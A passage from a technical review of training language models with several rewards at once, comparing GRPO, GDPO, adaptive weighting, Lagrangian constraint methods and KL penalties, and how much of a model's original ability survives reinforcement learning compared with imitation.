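GDPO did better on both objectives, though the gains over GRPO were modest and shrank in the larger model. The figure for GRPO without the division was 0%, even though that version distinguishes between totals of 1 and 2, so preserving this distinction is not enough. A likely explanation is that a correctness reward with a range of 6 outweighs a format reward with a range of 1. Ordinary GRPO partly makes up for this, because the division raises the format signal to full strength in groups where the answers differ only in format. Without the division, that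 signal stays small. If this explanation is right, much of GDPO's advantage here may come from correcting the scales.

Other developers have since adopted GDPO, though that alone doesn't show that it works better. For example, *APE* (2026) uses it for rewriting image prompts, and *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses it to train a search agent.

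### Rewards that are easier to earn

Rewards on the same scale can still differ in how hard they are to earn. Liu and colleagues trained three models on 40,000 competition-level maths problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. Both rewards were 0 or 1 and had equal weight, but stopping early is much easier than solving a hard problem. Under both GRPO and GDPO, the smallest model earned nearly all of the length reward within about 100 of the 500 training steps, while its accuracy fell. Accuracy then recovered more under GDPO than under GRPO, where it began to fall again after about 400 steps.

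The effect was clearest on AIME, a difficult American competition for school pupils:

| Model | AIME accuracy: original | GRPO | GDPO | Over 4,000 tokens: original | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

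Every trained model did worse on AIME than the model it started from. Results on four other maths tests were better. For example, the smallest model's accuracy on AMC, an easier competition, rose from 62.0% to 64.5% with GRPO and to 69.0% with GDPO. GDPO gave fewer overlong answers than GRPO in all 15 combinations of model and test. Its accuracy was higher in 10, equal in one and lower in four, although Liu and colleagues describe it as consistently better. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a gap of two or three points could be due to a single problem.

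The team tried to remedy this by giving the easy reward less weight. With the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, they kept the weight on correctness at 1 and reduced the weight on length in steps to 0.25. Lowering it as far as 0.5 made little difference. At 0.25, 4.9% of GRPO's AIME answers ran over the limit, up from 2.1%, and accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3%, still below the original model's 55.4%. For GRPO, this fits Vojnovic and Yun's analysis, in which a small weight may do little to limit a reward's effect.

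Liu and colleagues instead recommend making the easy reward conditional on the hard one, so that a short answer earns the length reward only if it is also correct. The next table shows results for both kinds of reward on the same model, averaged over the five maths tests. Each cell gives accuracy, then the share of answers over the length limit.

| Training | Length weight 1.0 | Length weight 0.25 |
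|---|---|---|
| GRPO, ordinary length reward | 68.3%, 0.9% | 68.8%, 2.1% |
| GDPO, ordinary length reward | 68.8%, 0.2% | 69.3%, 1.6% |
| GRPO, conditional length reward | 68.3%, 10.7% | 70.6%, 20.2% |
| GDPO, conditional length reward | 70.4%, 4.9% | 71.2%, 13.8% |

The original model scored 68.0%, with 54.2% of its answers over the limit. With the conditional reward, GDPO's accuracy on AIME also rose above the original model's, to 57.7%. The weights worked more predictably too, since lowering the weight on length now let noticeably more answers exceed the limit. At a weight of 0.25, switching to the conditional reward raised GRPO's average accuracy by 1.8 points, while switching from GRPO to GDPO with the ordinary reward raised it by 0.5. At a weight of 1.0, the conditional reward raised average accuracy only with GDPO.

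The covariance rule helps to explain why the condition works. Under a conditional reward, a wrong answer always earns zero. The covariance between correctness and the weighted reward R then simplifies to

Cov(correctness, R) = (mean of R) × (1 − accuracy)

which cannot be negative. In the three-answer example with shortness scored 0 or 5, the covariance was −0.375. If only correct answers can earn the shortness reward, the mean of R is 0.5 and the accuracy is 0.5, so the covariance becomes +0.25. Multiplying the rewards together, as *Aryabhata 2* does, has the same benefit.

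Even so, accuracy dipped slightly at the start of the conditional runs. One possible reason is that training on some prompts affects the model's answers to others, which the rule does not account for. Rewarding brevity on easy problems could make the model stop too soon on hard ones, where it may not produce a single correct answer to learn from.

The team also trained the 7-billion-parameter model to write code. With a reward for passing tests and a conditional reward for length, GDPO's pass rates were 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points higher than GRPO's on four sets of problems. The team then added a third reward for code that ran without errors. This brought the two methods' pass rates within a point of each other, but GDPO produced fewer errors and fewer overlong answers than GRPO on all four sets. Adding the third reward lowered GDPO's error rate on problems from the programming site Codeforces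 from 5.6% to 1.8%, but it also lowered the pass rate from 71.2% to 69.4%.

### Interference that depends on the model

In the maths runs, the easy reward was a limit on length. Lu and Jiang looked for the same problem using rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity, and a wider range of training methods. They trained three small models: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, and Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Each reward was 0 or 1, which limited differences in scale, and each counted for about a third of the weighted sum. They compared their own method with seven others, mainly using REINFORCE, which is simpler than GRPO and does not clip its updates.

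On one of the two Qwen2.5 models, the ordinary weighted sum and the dynamic weighting that Lu and colleagues had proposed earlier both quickly sacrificed accuracy for conciseness and clarity. GradNorm, which tries to balance the size of each objective's influence on the parameters, did the same on the other Qwen2.5 model. A Lagrangian method, which maximised accuracy and treated the other objectives as constraints, kept accuracy high but neglected conciseness and clarity. PAMA, which looks for updates that help every objective, also neglected them on one model. Yet some methods could improve all three objectives in Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Lu and Jiang present these results as training curves, which show the direction of each change more clearly than its size.

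Lu and Jiang tested whether accuracy and conciseness conflict by computing the direction in which each objective alone would move the model's parameters. These directions rarely opposed each other and became close to unrelated as training went on, yet accuracy still fell. If no two directions oppose each other, a small enough step along their weighted sum cannot make any objective worse. The drop in accuracy must therefore come from steps too large for this to hold, from noise in the estimates, or from brief conflicts that don't show up in the averages.

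Their explanation for the differences between models is also incomplete. They derive conditions under which training on a weighted reward reliably approaches its best result. Training is more likely to stall if the model assigns the best answer a low probability, if that answer scores barely higher than the rest, or if the updates for different tokens cancel out. These conditions are plausible, but the experiments do not measure them in the three models. The conditions also concern the weighted total, which can reach its maximum while one objective gets worse.

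Lu and Jiang's remedy is Covariance Targeted Weight Adaptation (CTWA). After each update, the software estimates the covariance between each objective's reward and the advantage, after clipping. If a running average of that covariance falls below a target, the software raises the objective's weight:

log wᵢ ← log wᵢ + 0.05 × (target − running average)

If the average is above the target, the weight stays the same. The targets were 0.15 for accuracy and 0.08 for each of the other objectives. The weight on accuracy grew fastest during training, as we would expect if accuracy was the hardest objective.

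CTWA gave the most balanced results overall. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base it had the highest accuracy of any method, with competitive conciseness and clarity. On the Qwen2.5 models it was slightly less accurate than the Lagrangian method but did better on the other two objectives. Results with GRPO were similar, except that PAMA and Tchebycheff scalarization also kept higher accuracy than CTWA on two models. However, PAMA failed to improve the other two objectives, and Tchebycheff scalarization collapsed completely under REINFORCE.

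The comparison somewhat favours CTWA. Lu and Jiang describe the three objectives as equally important, but they set the target for accuracy almost twice as high as the targets for the other two. The plain weighted sum did not prioritise accuracy in this way. A fairer test would also include a weighted sum with a larger fixed weight on accuracy. The experiments do show that a developer can detect a neglected objective during training with almost no extra computation, because training already computes the rewards and advantages.

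### Objectives that really conflict

No normalisation can satisfy two opposing objectives. Ichihara and colleagues set up such a case with AlpacaFarm, a collection of general instructions. One reward came from a learned model that tends to score long answers higher. The other was highest when an answer's length was within 10% of a reference answer's.

| Model | Training | Learned reward | Length reward |
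|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None | 5.55 | 0.42 |
| | GRPO | 5.81 | 0.36 |
| | MO-GRPO | 5.51 | 0.44 |
| Llama | None | 5.26 | 0.42 |
| | GRPO | 5.56 | 0.37 |
| | MO-GRPO | 5.28 | 0.42 |

GRPO improved the learned reward but worsened the length score. MO-GRPO left both scores almost unchanged. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the best behaviour when both rewards matter and conflict, although it also means the training achieved very little.

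Their formula explains the stalemate. For two normalised rewards whose correlation with each other is ρ, each reward's correlation with the advantage is

√((1 + ρ) / 2)

Uncorrelated rewards give 0.71, as before. In the three-answer example, most short answers are wrong, so ρ is about −0.82 and the result is 0.30. If the two rewards are exact opposites, the result is zero, so the model learns nothing.

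With two equally weighted rewards this quantity is never negative, so normalising them protects both, at least to first order. With three, this protection can fail. If accuracy has a correlation of −0.6 with both brevity and format, its net signal is proportional to 1 − 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.2, and accuracy falls. Two easy objectives that are positively correlated can therefore reduce performance on a harder one even after normalisation. CTWA would raise the weight on accuracy in this case. If two rewards are exact opposites, however, no weights can give both a positive covariance, and the developer has to decide which matters more.

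It can be hard to tell whether two objectives really conflict or one is just harder to meet than the other. On AIME, the 7-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO and the ordinary length reward scored 53.1%, with almost no answers over the length limit. With the conditional reward it scored 57.7%, but 12.3% of answers were over the limit, so there is a trade-off between these two models. The original model scored 55.4%, with 85.6% over the limit, so training with the conditional reward improved both objectives. The conflict appeared only when the model was already close to meeting the length limit.

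### Drift from the original model

None of the three teams reported the KL divergence from the original model or tested the trained models on tasks unrelated to the rewards. Most of their training runs did include a KL penalty, with β at 0.04 for translation, 0.001 for tool calling and most of Lu and Jiang's runs, and 0.0005 for maths and code. The original models' scores show how much performance on the rewarded objectives changed, but not whether other behaviour was preserved.

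Llama's switch from Chinese to other languages is indirect evidence about preservation. It was a large, unintended change in behaviour, and it happened with a KL penalty forty times as large as in the tool-calling runs. A penalty of that size evidently did not guarantee that the model would keep its original behaviour.

The lower AIME scores are more ambiguous, because the models may have lost some mathematical ability or may have kept it but stopped reasoning before using it. Researchers could test this by making the trained models reason for longer. If accuracy recovered, that would suggest training had changed the models' behaviour more than their ability.

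A better balance between the rewards also doesn't imply less drift. GDPO rescales its advantages to a standard size, so it changes which answers training reinforces but doesn't necessarily reduce how far the model moves. MO-GRPO's almost unchanged scores on AlpacaFarm aren't evidence that it preserved the model's behaviour, since a model's answers could change in many other ways while their average length and learned reward stayed the same.

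## Training experiments: adjusting weights and setting constraints

When one reward is much easier to earn than the others, weights that suit the start of training may not suit the end, so some methods change the weights as the model learns. CTWA does this by estimating covariances. Other methods use the model's test scores, each objective's effect on the parameters, or the spread of the rewards. In constraint methods, the developer instead sets minimum standards, and the software finds weights that meet them.

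### Rewarding progress on test scores

Lu and colleagues proposed two methods, which they tested mainly by training Qwen3-8B on competition maths problems. An answer earned the accuracy reward if it matched the known solution, and the clarity reward if it contained explicit steps, marked by words such as "first" and "second". The conciseness reward compared an answer's length with the average length of earlier answers, so the standard became stricter as answers got shorter.

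Their first method keeps the developer's weights and changes the size of the whole reward. After each training step, the software:

1. scores the model on a validation set, with a separate average for each objective;
2. calculates how much these scores add to the *hypervolume*, the region of outcomes that the best versions so far equal or exceed;
3. multiplies every reward in the next step by 0.5 + 1.5 · tanh(added hypervolume).

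With two objectives, the hypervolume is an area. If the best earlier version scored 0.8 on accuracy and 0.5 on clarity, it covers 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. A new version that scores 0.7 on accuracy and 0.8 on clarity extends the covered area to 0.61. The added area is 0.21, so the software multiplies the next rewards by 0.81. If the new version had added no area, the software would have multiplied them by 0.5.

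Lu and colleagues compared this method with fixed weights in nine settings, using three sets of weights and three algorithms: GRPO, REINFORCE and RLOO, which compares each answer with the average of the others. The method did better on all three objectives in four settings. The GRPO results are hard to interpret. If the team kept GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation, scaling every reward equally would not change the advantages. Yet in one GRPO comparison, accuracy rose from 83.2% to 85.0% and the average answer shrank from 701 tokens to 619, so differences of that size may be due to chance.

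### Following the gradients

The second method does change the weights. For each objective, the software computes a gradient, the direction in which the model's parameters would have to move to raise that objective fastest. It then multiplies the gradient by the sum of all the gradients (a dot product) and updates the weight:

Iᵢ = gᵢ · (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₖ)

wᵢ ← wᵢ · exp(c · Iᵢ)

Finally, it rescales the weights to add up to one. The constant c sets how fast the weights change, and it shrinks during training so that no weight goes to zero or one. An objective gains weight if its gradient is large or points the same way as the others.

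Suppose the gradients for accuracy, clarity and conciseness are (0.6, 0), (0.4, 0.2) and (0, 0.1). Their sum is (1.0, 0.3), so the signals are 0.60, 0.46 and 0.03. With equal starting weights and c = 1, one update changes the weights to 0.41 for accuracy, 0.36 for clarity and 0.23 for conciseness. In the real runs, the weight on conciseness also fell quickly to about 0.2, and most of the lost weight went to accuracy.

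The table shows accuracy, average length in tokens and clarity. Each figure is an average over the versions of the model on that run's Pareto front.

| Algorithm | Fixed, accuracy at 0.5 | Fixed, equal | Fixed, accuracy at 0.25 | Gradient-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 83.6%, 831, 0.948 | 83.0%, 861, 0.960 | 83.5%, 842, 0.950 | 83.6%, 650, 0.980 |
| REINFORCE | 76.4%, 1,375, 0.830 | 76.0%, 1,336, 0.850 | 75.5%, 1,361, 0.825 | 80.2%, 1,202, 0.868 |
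| RLOO | 81.5%, 1,100, 0.905 | 82.0%, 847, 0.937 | 83.0%, 824, 0.940 | 82.0%, 701, 0.980 |

With GRPO, the method shortened answers by about a fifth without losing accuracy. However, these runs used a declining learning rate and almost no clipping. In the hypervolume experiments, which used a constant learning rate and ordinary clipping, GRPO with a fixed weight of 0.25 on accuracy had already reached 83.7%, 650 tokens and 0.970. Adaptive weights may therefore look better partly because they were compared with fixed weights under settings that suited fixed weights badly. The gain with REINFORCE is more convincing because it was nearly four points of accuracy, and neither set of fixed-weight runs reached the same accuracy.

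Two other models, Ministral-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, consistently lost accuracy when their answers got shorter, and both methods gained little. In Lu and Jiang's later experiments, dynamic weighting lowered the accuracy of a Qwen2.5 model, which also suggests that the results depend on the starting model.

Lu and colleagues measured KL divergence between models trained on different objectives. A model trained only for accuracy stayed close to one trained only for clarity, while one trained only for conciseness moved steadily away from both. Because these measurements compare the trained models only with each other, they do not show how far any of them moved from the original. The team also did not test abilities outside the training tasks.

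### Watching the spread of the rewards

Calculating a separate gradient for every objective takes a lot of compute. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) proposed a signal that takes less, because it needs only the rewards the software has already calculated. The method, stage-aware dynamic weighting (SAW), responds to objectives that the model learns at different times. In a tool-calling run with GRPO, for example, the correctness reward levelled off after 25 to 30 steps, while the format reward stayed near zero until then and rose later.

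For each batch of answers, SAW computes the *coefficient of variation* (CV) of each reward, its standard deviation divided by its mean. The weight is that reward's share of the total:

wᵢ = CVᵢ / (CV₁ + CV₂ + … + CVₖ)

If a reward is either 0 or 1 and a share p of the answers earn it, its CV is √((1 − p)/p). A reward that 90% of answers earn has a CV of 0.33, and one that 10% earn has a CV of 3. SAW would give them weights of 0.1 and 0.9, although both have a standard deviation of 0.3. The method therefore gives more weight to rewards that the model seldom earns. For rewards that can be negative, the software first shifts the scale so that the lowest possible score is about zero.

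The next table compares SAW with plain GRPO, GDPO and the gradient method. The first two columns give accuracy on a newer version of the Berkeley tool-use test, and the third gives an AI judge's score out of 20 for summaries of Reddit posts.

| Training | 1.5B model | 3B model | Summaries, 1.5B model | Extra time per step, tool calling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.25% | 34.57% | 14.69 | |
| GRPO | 32.55% | 36.27% | 18.20 | |
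| GRPO, gradient-based | 33.41% | 35.60% | 18.76 | 159–189% |
| GRPO, SAW | 33.53% | 36.35% | 18.80 | 1–3% |
| GDPO | 33.82% | 35.58% | 18.80 | |
| GDPO, gradient-based | 33.93% | 36.43% | 18.94 | 159–188% |
| GDPO, SAW | 34.02% | 36.62% | 19.07 | 1–2% |

The time saving is clear, but the accuracy gains are not. With GRPO on the larger model, SAW raised accuracy by 0.08 percentage points. The scores average four evaluations of each trained model, so they don't show how much the results would vary between training runs. The summaries improved more, but the same AI judge supplied both the training rewards and the final scores, so the model may partly have learned that judge's preferences.

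When combined with GRPO, SAW also lets a reward dominate because of its scale. Multiplying a reward by five does not change its CV, so its weight stays the same and its influence on the total grows fivefold. GDPO's normalisation prevents this. He and colleagues tested only pairs of rewards, switched off the KL penalty in the training loss and did not test untrained abilities, so their results concern balance between rewards and do not show whether training preserves the model's original behaviour.

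### Floors and multipliers

A developer may find it easier to say "at least 80% of answers must be correct" than to choose a weight for correctness. Constraint methods accept this kind of instruction. They maximise one objective and give each of the others a floor, or a ceiling if the objective is something to avoid. Each floor has a *multiplier*, λ, which acts as that objective's weight and changes after every update:

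λ ← max(0, λ + η · (floor − measured score))

The multiplier λ rises while the model scores below the floor and falls while it scores above it. For example, if the maths assistant is trained to maximise brevity with an accuracy floor of 80%, the weighted reward is brevity + λ · accuracy. The table shows three updates with invented scores, a step size η of 5 and a starting multiplier of 1.

| Update | Measured accuracy | Change in λ | New λ |
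|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 5 × 0.10 = +0.50 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 76% | 5 × 0.04 = +0.20 | 1.70 |
| 3 | 84% | 5 × (−0.04) = −0.20 | 1.50 |

If accuracy stays above 80%, the multiplier keeps falling and the brevity reward regains influence. If the model cannot reach 80%, the multiplier grows without limit, so developers usually cap it.

A floor set below the original model's score also allows performance to decline. If the original assistant was right 90% of the time, an accuracy floor of 80% lets training give up as much as ten percentage points of accuracy for brevity. A developer who wants to preserve accuracy would have to set the floor at the original model's score.

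Researchers began applying the method to language models in 2023. *BeaverTails* (2023) used it to train Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, and reported lower harm and higher helpfulness, as measured by learned scoring models. *Safe RLHF* (2023) developed the method further. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), Safe RLHF trains one model on people's judgements of helpfulness and another on their judgements of harm, then trains the language model to maximise helpfulness minus a KL penalty while keeping average harm below a ceiling.

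*Safe RLHF* keeps a stricter safety constraint from weakening the KL penalty that ties the model to the original. As the multiplier λ rises, the total reward grows, which would make a fixed penalty weaker by comparison. The software therefore divides the reward and cost terms by 1 + λ, so that their weights, 1/(1 + λ) and λ/(1 + λ), always add up to one. It also attaches half of the KL penalty to each term, so the total penalty stays the same whatever the value of λ.

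*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty instead of an adaptive multiplier, and applies it only while average harm is above the ceiling. This removes one source of instability, but the developer has to choose a penalty large enough to work. Like *Safe RLHF*, it limits average harm, so a model can stay within the limit while giving a few very harmful answers among many harmless ones.

### Constraints on current models

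In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to GRPO. They found that the multipliers work poorly if the rewards are summed before they are normalised, because raising one multiplier changes the standard deviation that divides all the rewards. Their version normalises each reward first, as GDPO does, and then applies the multipliers.

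Qwen2.5-Instruct models were trained on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The training minimised response length while requiring minimum scores for correctness, format and giving a whole number as the answer.

| Model | GDPO: correct, tokens | Constrained GRPO: correct, tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 62.9%, 297 | 71.2%, 293 |
| 3B | 77.0%, 330 | 80.2%, 350 |
| 7B | 76.8%, 127 | 88.7%, 257 |

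At 1.5 billion parameters, the constrained model was much more accurate than the other model, with answers of the same length. At 7 billion, it was again more accurate, but its answers were twice as long. It gave up brevity for accuracy, consistent with its floor on correctness. The comparison leaves out the original models' scores, so it cannot show whether training preserved their accuracy.

A second experiment gives some evidence on that question. Girgis and colleagues trained a vision-language model to imitate human drivers, then applied reinforcement learning with rewards for safety, progress and comfort. None of these rewards was for following the human's path, so the model's distance from that path is a rough measure of how much of the imitation survived. In ordinary driving scenes, GRPO with equal fixed weights increased the distance to 3.6 times its original value, while training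 with constraints increased it to 1.3 times. The share of scenes in which the model stayed inside the drivable area fell from 78.9% to 62.5% with equal weights but rose to 92.8% with constraints. This is a single driving test, and hand-tuned fixed weights kept the distance almost as low, at 1.4 times. Still, it suggests that the balance between rewards affects how much unrewarded behaviour survives.

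Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, tested safety constraints by training Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model that reads images and text, to help with at most 10% of harmful requests and refuse at most 10% of harmless ones. A second model scored the answers and overestimated how often harmless requests were refused. Its average estimate was 18%, but the actual rate was only 2%. Because the 10% limit always appeared to be exceeded, the software kept raising the multiplier that penalised refusals, which worked against the training to refuse harmful requests.

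Han corrected the scorer's estimates using a few hundred labelled answers. On new harmful requests, the original model gave harmful help 17.1% of the time. Ordinary GRPO reduced this to 8.9%, constraints with the uncorrected scorer to 7.6%, and constraints with the corrected scorer to 4.8%, averaged over three runs. These constrained runs normalised each reward separately. When Han instead used GRPO's ordinary normalisation with the corrected scorer, the rate was 10.2%, because dividing by the standard deviation cancelled the multiplier.

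Han also tested general ability, which few studies with several rewards do. On 300 questions about images from the MMBench test, the original model got 79.0%, and the models trained with this scorer got between 78.0% and 80.7%. This is evidence that training with several rewards preserved the model's general ability, but the training lasted only 80 steps, and 300 questions are too few to reliably detect a loss of two or three points.

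### Making closeness to the original an objective

The same machinery can control how far a model drifts. Instead of choosing β, the developer sets a ceiling on the KL divergence from the original model, and β becomes the multiplier:

β ← max(0, β + η · (measured KL − target))

An adaptive controller raises the KL penalty coefficient, β, when the model's divergence is above a target and lowers it when the divergence is below. In the three-answer example with β at 0.5, changing the shortness score from 0 or 1 to 0 or 5 raised the divergence from 0.07 to 0.56 nats. A controller with a target of 0.07 would raise β to about 2.5. The long, correct answer would then keep 22% of the probability, compared with under 1% when β is fixed at 0.5, but accuracy would still fall from 50% to about 38%. A KL target limits the total change, but an oversized reward can still account for most of that change.

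A KL ceiling can also conflict with the other constraints. Raising accuracy on that problem from 50% to 80% requires a divergence of at least 0.19 nats, whatever the training method. With a ceiling of 0.07 nats, the model could not meet both the accuracy and closeness constraints, so their multipliers would keep rising until one reached its cap.

Moskovitz and co-authors reversed the roles in 2023, according to *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025). Their method makes closeness to the original the objective and requires each reward to reach a target value. The developer finds the target by training without a KL penalty and noting where a trusted measure of quality stops rising along with the reward. With a single reward r, the method maximises

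λ · (average r − target) − KL(π ‖ π₀)

Dividing by λ shows that 1/λ acts as β. The penalty weakens until the reward reaches its target and strengthens if the reward overshoots. This is the most natural formulation for a developer who wants to leave the rest of the model alone, because the objective is to meet the targets with the smallest change.

A fixed β gives no such control over distance. Han kept β at 0.02, but the final divergence still ranged from 0.024 to 0.048 in single runs that differed only in how the software calculated advantages. The run that drifted furthest was also the safest, so part of its safety gain may have come from a larger change to the model. *SafeDojo* (2026), which trains a robot-control model under safety constraints, sets β to zero and relies on clipping, so its objective does not limit the total distance from the original model. None of these experiments compares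 an adapted β with a fixed one on tasks outside the training, so the argument that KL controllers protect against forgetting is still theoretical.

### Whose priorities the weights express

One objection to adaptive weights is that they move the target of training. With fixed rewards, weights and β, the closed form determines one best policy before training starts. If the weights keep changing, so does that policy, and the final balance depends partly on what the model happened to learn first. The update rule can also contain an unstated value judgement. Lu and colleagues present their gradient method as suitable when no human preferences are available, but they derive it by maximising the unweighted sum of the objectives, which counts them equally.

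SAW instead gives less weight to an objective that the model has mastered, which is reasonable for format but may be dangerous for safety. Suppose 99% of a model's answers earn a safety reward and 50% earn a correctness reward. Their CVs are 0.10 and 1, so safety gets about 9% of the weight. If safety fell to 90%, its share would rise only to 25%. To allow for this, He and colleagues let the developer multiply SAW's weights by fixed priorities, but the developer then has to choose those priorities, and SAW was supposed to make that choice easier.

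Fixed weights also involve such choices, through the scales of the rewards. Girgis and colleagues confirm that a reward's effective weight in GRPO depends on its spread, so it can change during training even if the stated weight stays the same. Setting the weight for correctness to 0.5 therefore doesn't determine how much correctness will count.

This reply shows that fixed weights aren't neutral, but it doesn't make adaptive weights any easier to inspect. Constraints are easier to inspect, because people can debate a limit of 10% on harmful answers without knowing anything about gradients, and can check afterwards whether the model met it. Han's results show that this check needs an independent judge, since the rate given by the scorer used in training may be wrong. A constraint also protects only what the developer thought to list. Han's limit on refusing harmless requests is a useful example,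 since the original model rarely refused them and the limit was meant to keep it that way. Developers could use the original model's scores to set similar minimums for other abilities they want to keep, though they would have to run the extra tests throughout training.

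## Before-and-after tests of outputs and abilities

The experiments on weights and constraints mostly scored models on the rewarded objectives. To find out what else changed, researchers test a model on unrelated tasks before and after training. Most of these tests use models trained on a single reward, so they are better evidence about reinforcement learning in general than about competing rewards.

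### Reinforcement learning compared with imitation

Researchers usually compare reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate a fixed set of example answers. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths problems, chemistry questions or tool use. They trained some models using GRPO with a single reward, 1 for success and 0 for failure, and no KL penalty. They trained others using supervised fine-tuning, with example answers generated by DeepSeek R1 for maths and GPT-4o for chemistry. They then ran all the models on six unrelated tests covering common sense, factual knowledge, instruction-following and programming.

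The models trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly the same scores on the old tests as they improved on the new task. The models trained by imitation got worse on the old tests, most sharply when the new task was maths. However, the team trained dozens of models with each method and kept only those within two points of the best trade-off between new and old abilities. The comparison therefore shows what each method can do with well-chosen settings, and a developer can choose settings this way only by testing the old abilities.

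Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same pattern in four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They too used a single reward of 0 or 1, with a KL penalty of β = 0.05. They trained each model on instruction-following, general knowledge or Countdown, a puzzle where you combine given numbers to reach a target. The table shows, in percentage points, the gain on the trained task and the average drop on the other tasks, which included a maths test and two safety tests. A negative drop is an improvement.

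| Model | Trained task | Imitation: gain, drop | GRPO: gain, drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instructions | 25.2, 27.8 | 18.4, 3.4 |
| | Knowledge | 11.1, 38.5 | 14.6, −0.2 |
| | Countdown | 25.5, 36.4 | 60.4, −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Instructions | 24.2, 5.6 | 17.0, 0.2 |
| | Knowledge | 9.4, 14.6 | 8.4, 0.2 |
| | Countdown | 10.4, 29.2 | 29.2, −0.3 |

GRPO and imitation also had different effects on ordinary conversation. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's replies with GPT-4's, the original Llama won 41.6% of the time. After training on Countdown, it won 42.0% of the time if trained with GRPO and never if trained by imitation.

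This is good evidence that reinforcement learning on one narrow reward can leave other abilities mostly intact, but weaker evidence that nothing was lost, because a gain on one task can hide a loss on another when results are averaged. Training on human preferences has a longer record of side effects, including the regressions OpenAI found in its early assistant, InstructGPT.

### Digits, clothes and the nearest solution

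To find out why training by imitation causes more forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues needed a task small enough to repeat hundreds of times. They taught a small neural network to label images of handwritten digits and of clothes. In the digit task, which they call ParityMNIST after the standard MNIST collection of digit images, any label of the right parity counted as correct, so the network could label a 4 with any even digit. They then trained the network further on digits alone and measured how much worse it became at labelling clothes.

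Many policies are perfectly accurate on this task, and some are much closer to the original network than others. Suppose the original network, when shown a 4, gives each even label 16% probability and each odd label 4%. Removing the odd labels and rescaling gives each even label 20%, and the KL divergence from the original is 0.22 nats. A network that always answers 0 is equally accurate, but its divergence is 1.83 nats.

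The network forgot more under imitation than under reinforcement learning. Imitation forced it towards particular labels, such as 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one, while reinforcement learning let it settle on any accurate policy. But when Shenfeld and colleagues plotted forgetting against KL divergence, the runs from both methods fell on the same curve. KL(π₀ ‖ π), measured on the digits, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. The opposite direction, which is used in the KL penalty, accounted for 93%, while measures of how far the network's weights had moved accounted for 34–58%.

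If forgetting depends on distance from the original network, imitation should cause little forgetting when the examples are close to what the network already does. The team tested this by calculating, for each image, the perfectly accurate distribution closest to the original network's, which is the filtered model described earlier (the original without its wrong answers). A network that imitated labels drawn from this distribution forgot less than one trained by reinforcement learning. Another network, which imitated the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning, forgot about as much as the network it imitated. In this setting, then, forgetting depended on the network's final distribution, not on the training method.

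Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under idealised conditions, reinforcement learning with a single 0-or-1 reward ends at the perfectly scoring policy closest to the original, even without a KL penalty, because training starts from the original and reweights its answers step by step. The proof assumes that the possible policies form a mathematically convenient family, but a neural network's policies generally do not.

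The result may be less reassuring for weighted rewards. In the three-answer maths example, the nearest policy that is always correct is 0.69 nats from the original, while the nearest that is always both correct and short is 2.30 nats away. If forgetting increases with KL divergence, adding a second objective and training until the model fully meets both should cause more forgetting, but Shenfeld and colleagues did not test this.

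### Why the model's own answers matter

Chen and colleagues explain the same pattern differently, starting from a puzzle about the two directions of KL divergence. Imitation minimises KL(π* ‖ π), where π* is the ideal policy, which pushes the model to cover everything π* does. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises KL(π ‖ π*), so the model can concentrate on one part of π* and drop the rest. This suggests that reinforcement learning should cause more forgetting than imitation.

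One simulation compared reinforcement learning with imitation using simple bell curves. The ideal policy had two peaks, an old one for existing knowledge and a new one for the new task. When the model could form only a single peak, the usual reasoning held. By the time the model had learned the new task, it had lost 0.70 of its overlap with the old peak under reinforcement learning and 0.64 under imitation.

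The result reversed when the model started with two peaks, one already close to the old peak. Reinforcement learning moved the other peak to the new task and left the old one almost intact, while imitation lost 0.12 of the overlap. A language model that can already do many things is probably closer to this case. But when Chen and colleagues moved the new task further from anything the model already did, reinforcement learning began to cause forgetting too.

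They then tested what protects real models from forgetting. Removing the KL penalty made little difference, except when they trained Llama models on instructions. REINFORCE, which lacks GRPO's comparison with the group, learned less but also forgot much less than imitation. The remaining explanation was that the model learns from answers it has just written itself, known as *on-policy* data. Shenfeld and colleagues reached the same conclusion by comparing four algorithms on chemistry questions. The two that used on-policy data kept the model closer to the original, whether or not they also learned from wrong answers.

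The answers do need to come from a recent version of the model. Chen and colleagues had the original model write five answers to each problem, discarded the wrong ones and trained the model to imitate the rest. With the smallest Llama model and the knowledge task, this lowered scores on other tasks by 34.6 points, compared with 0.3 for GRPO. That seems to contradict the digit experiment, where the ideal target was the filtered model, because a model's own correct answers are samples from its filtered version.

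A likely explanation is that the trained model never matched that target. Its divergence from the original was 39.3, compared with 4.1 for GRPO. With only a few answers per problem, the model may have memorised those answers instead of learning the distribution they came from. When the team had the current model write new answers at the start of each pass through the data, imitation caused little or no forgetting. This method is useful to developers who find full reinforcement learning too expensive. The results also suggest that the choice of examples does not protect a model if training overfits them.

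### Does KL divergence predict forgetting?

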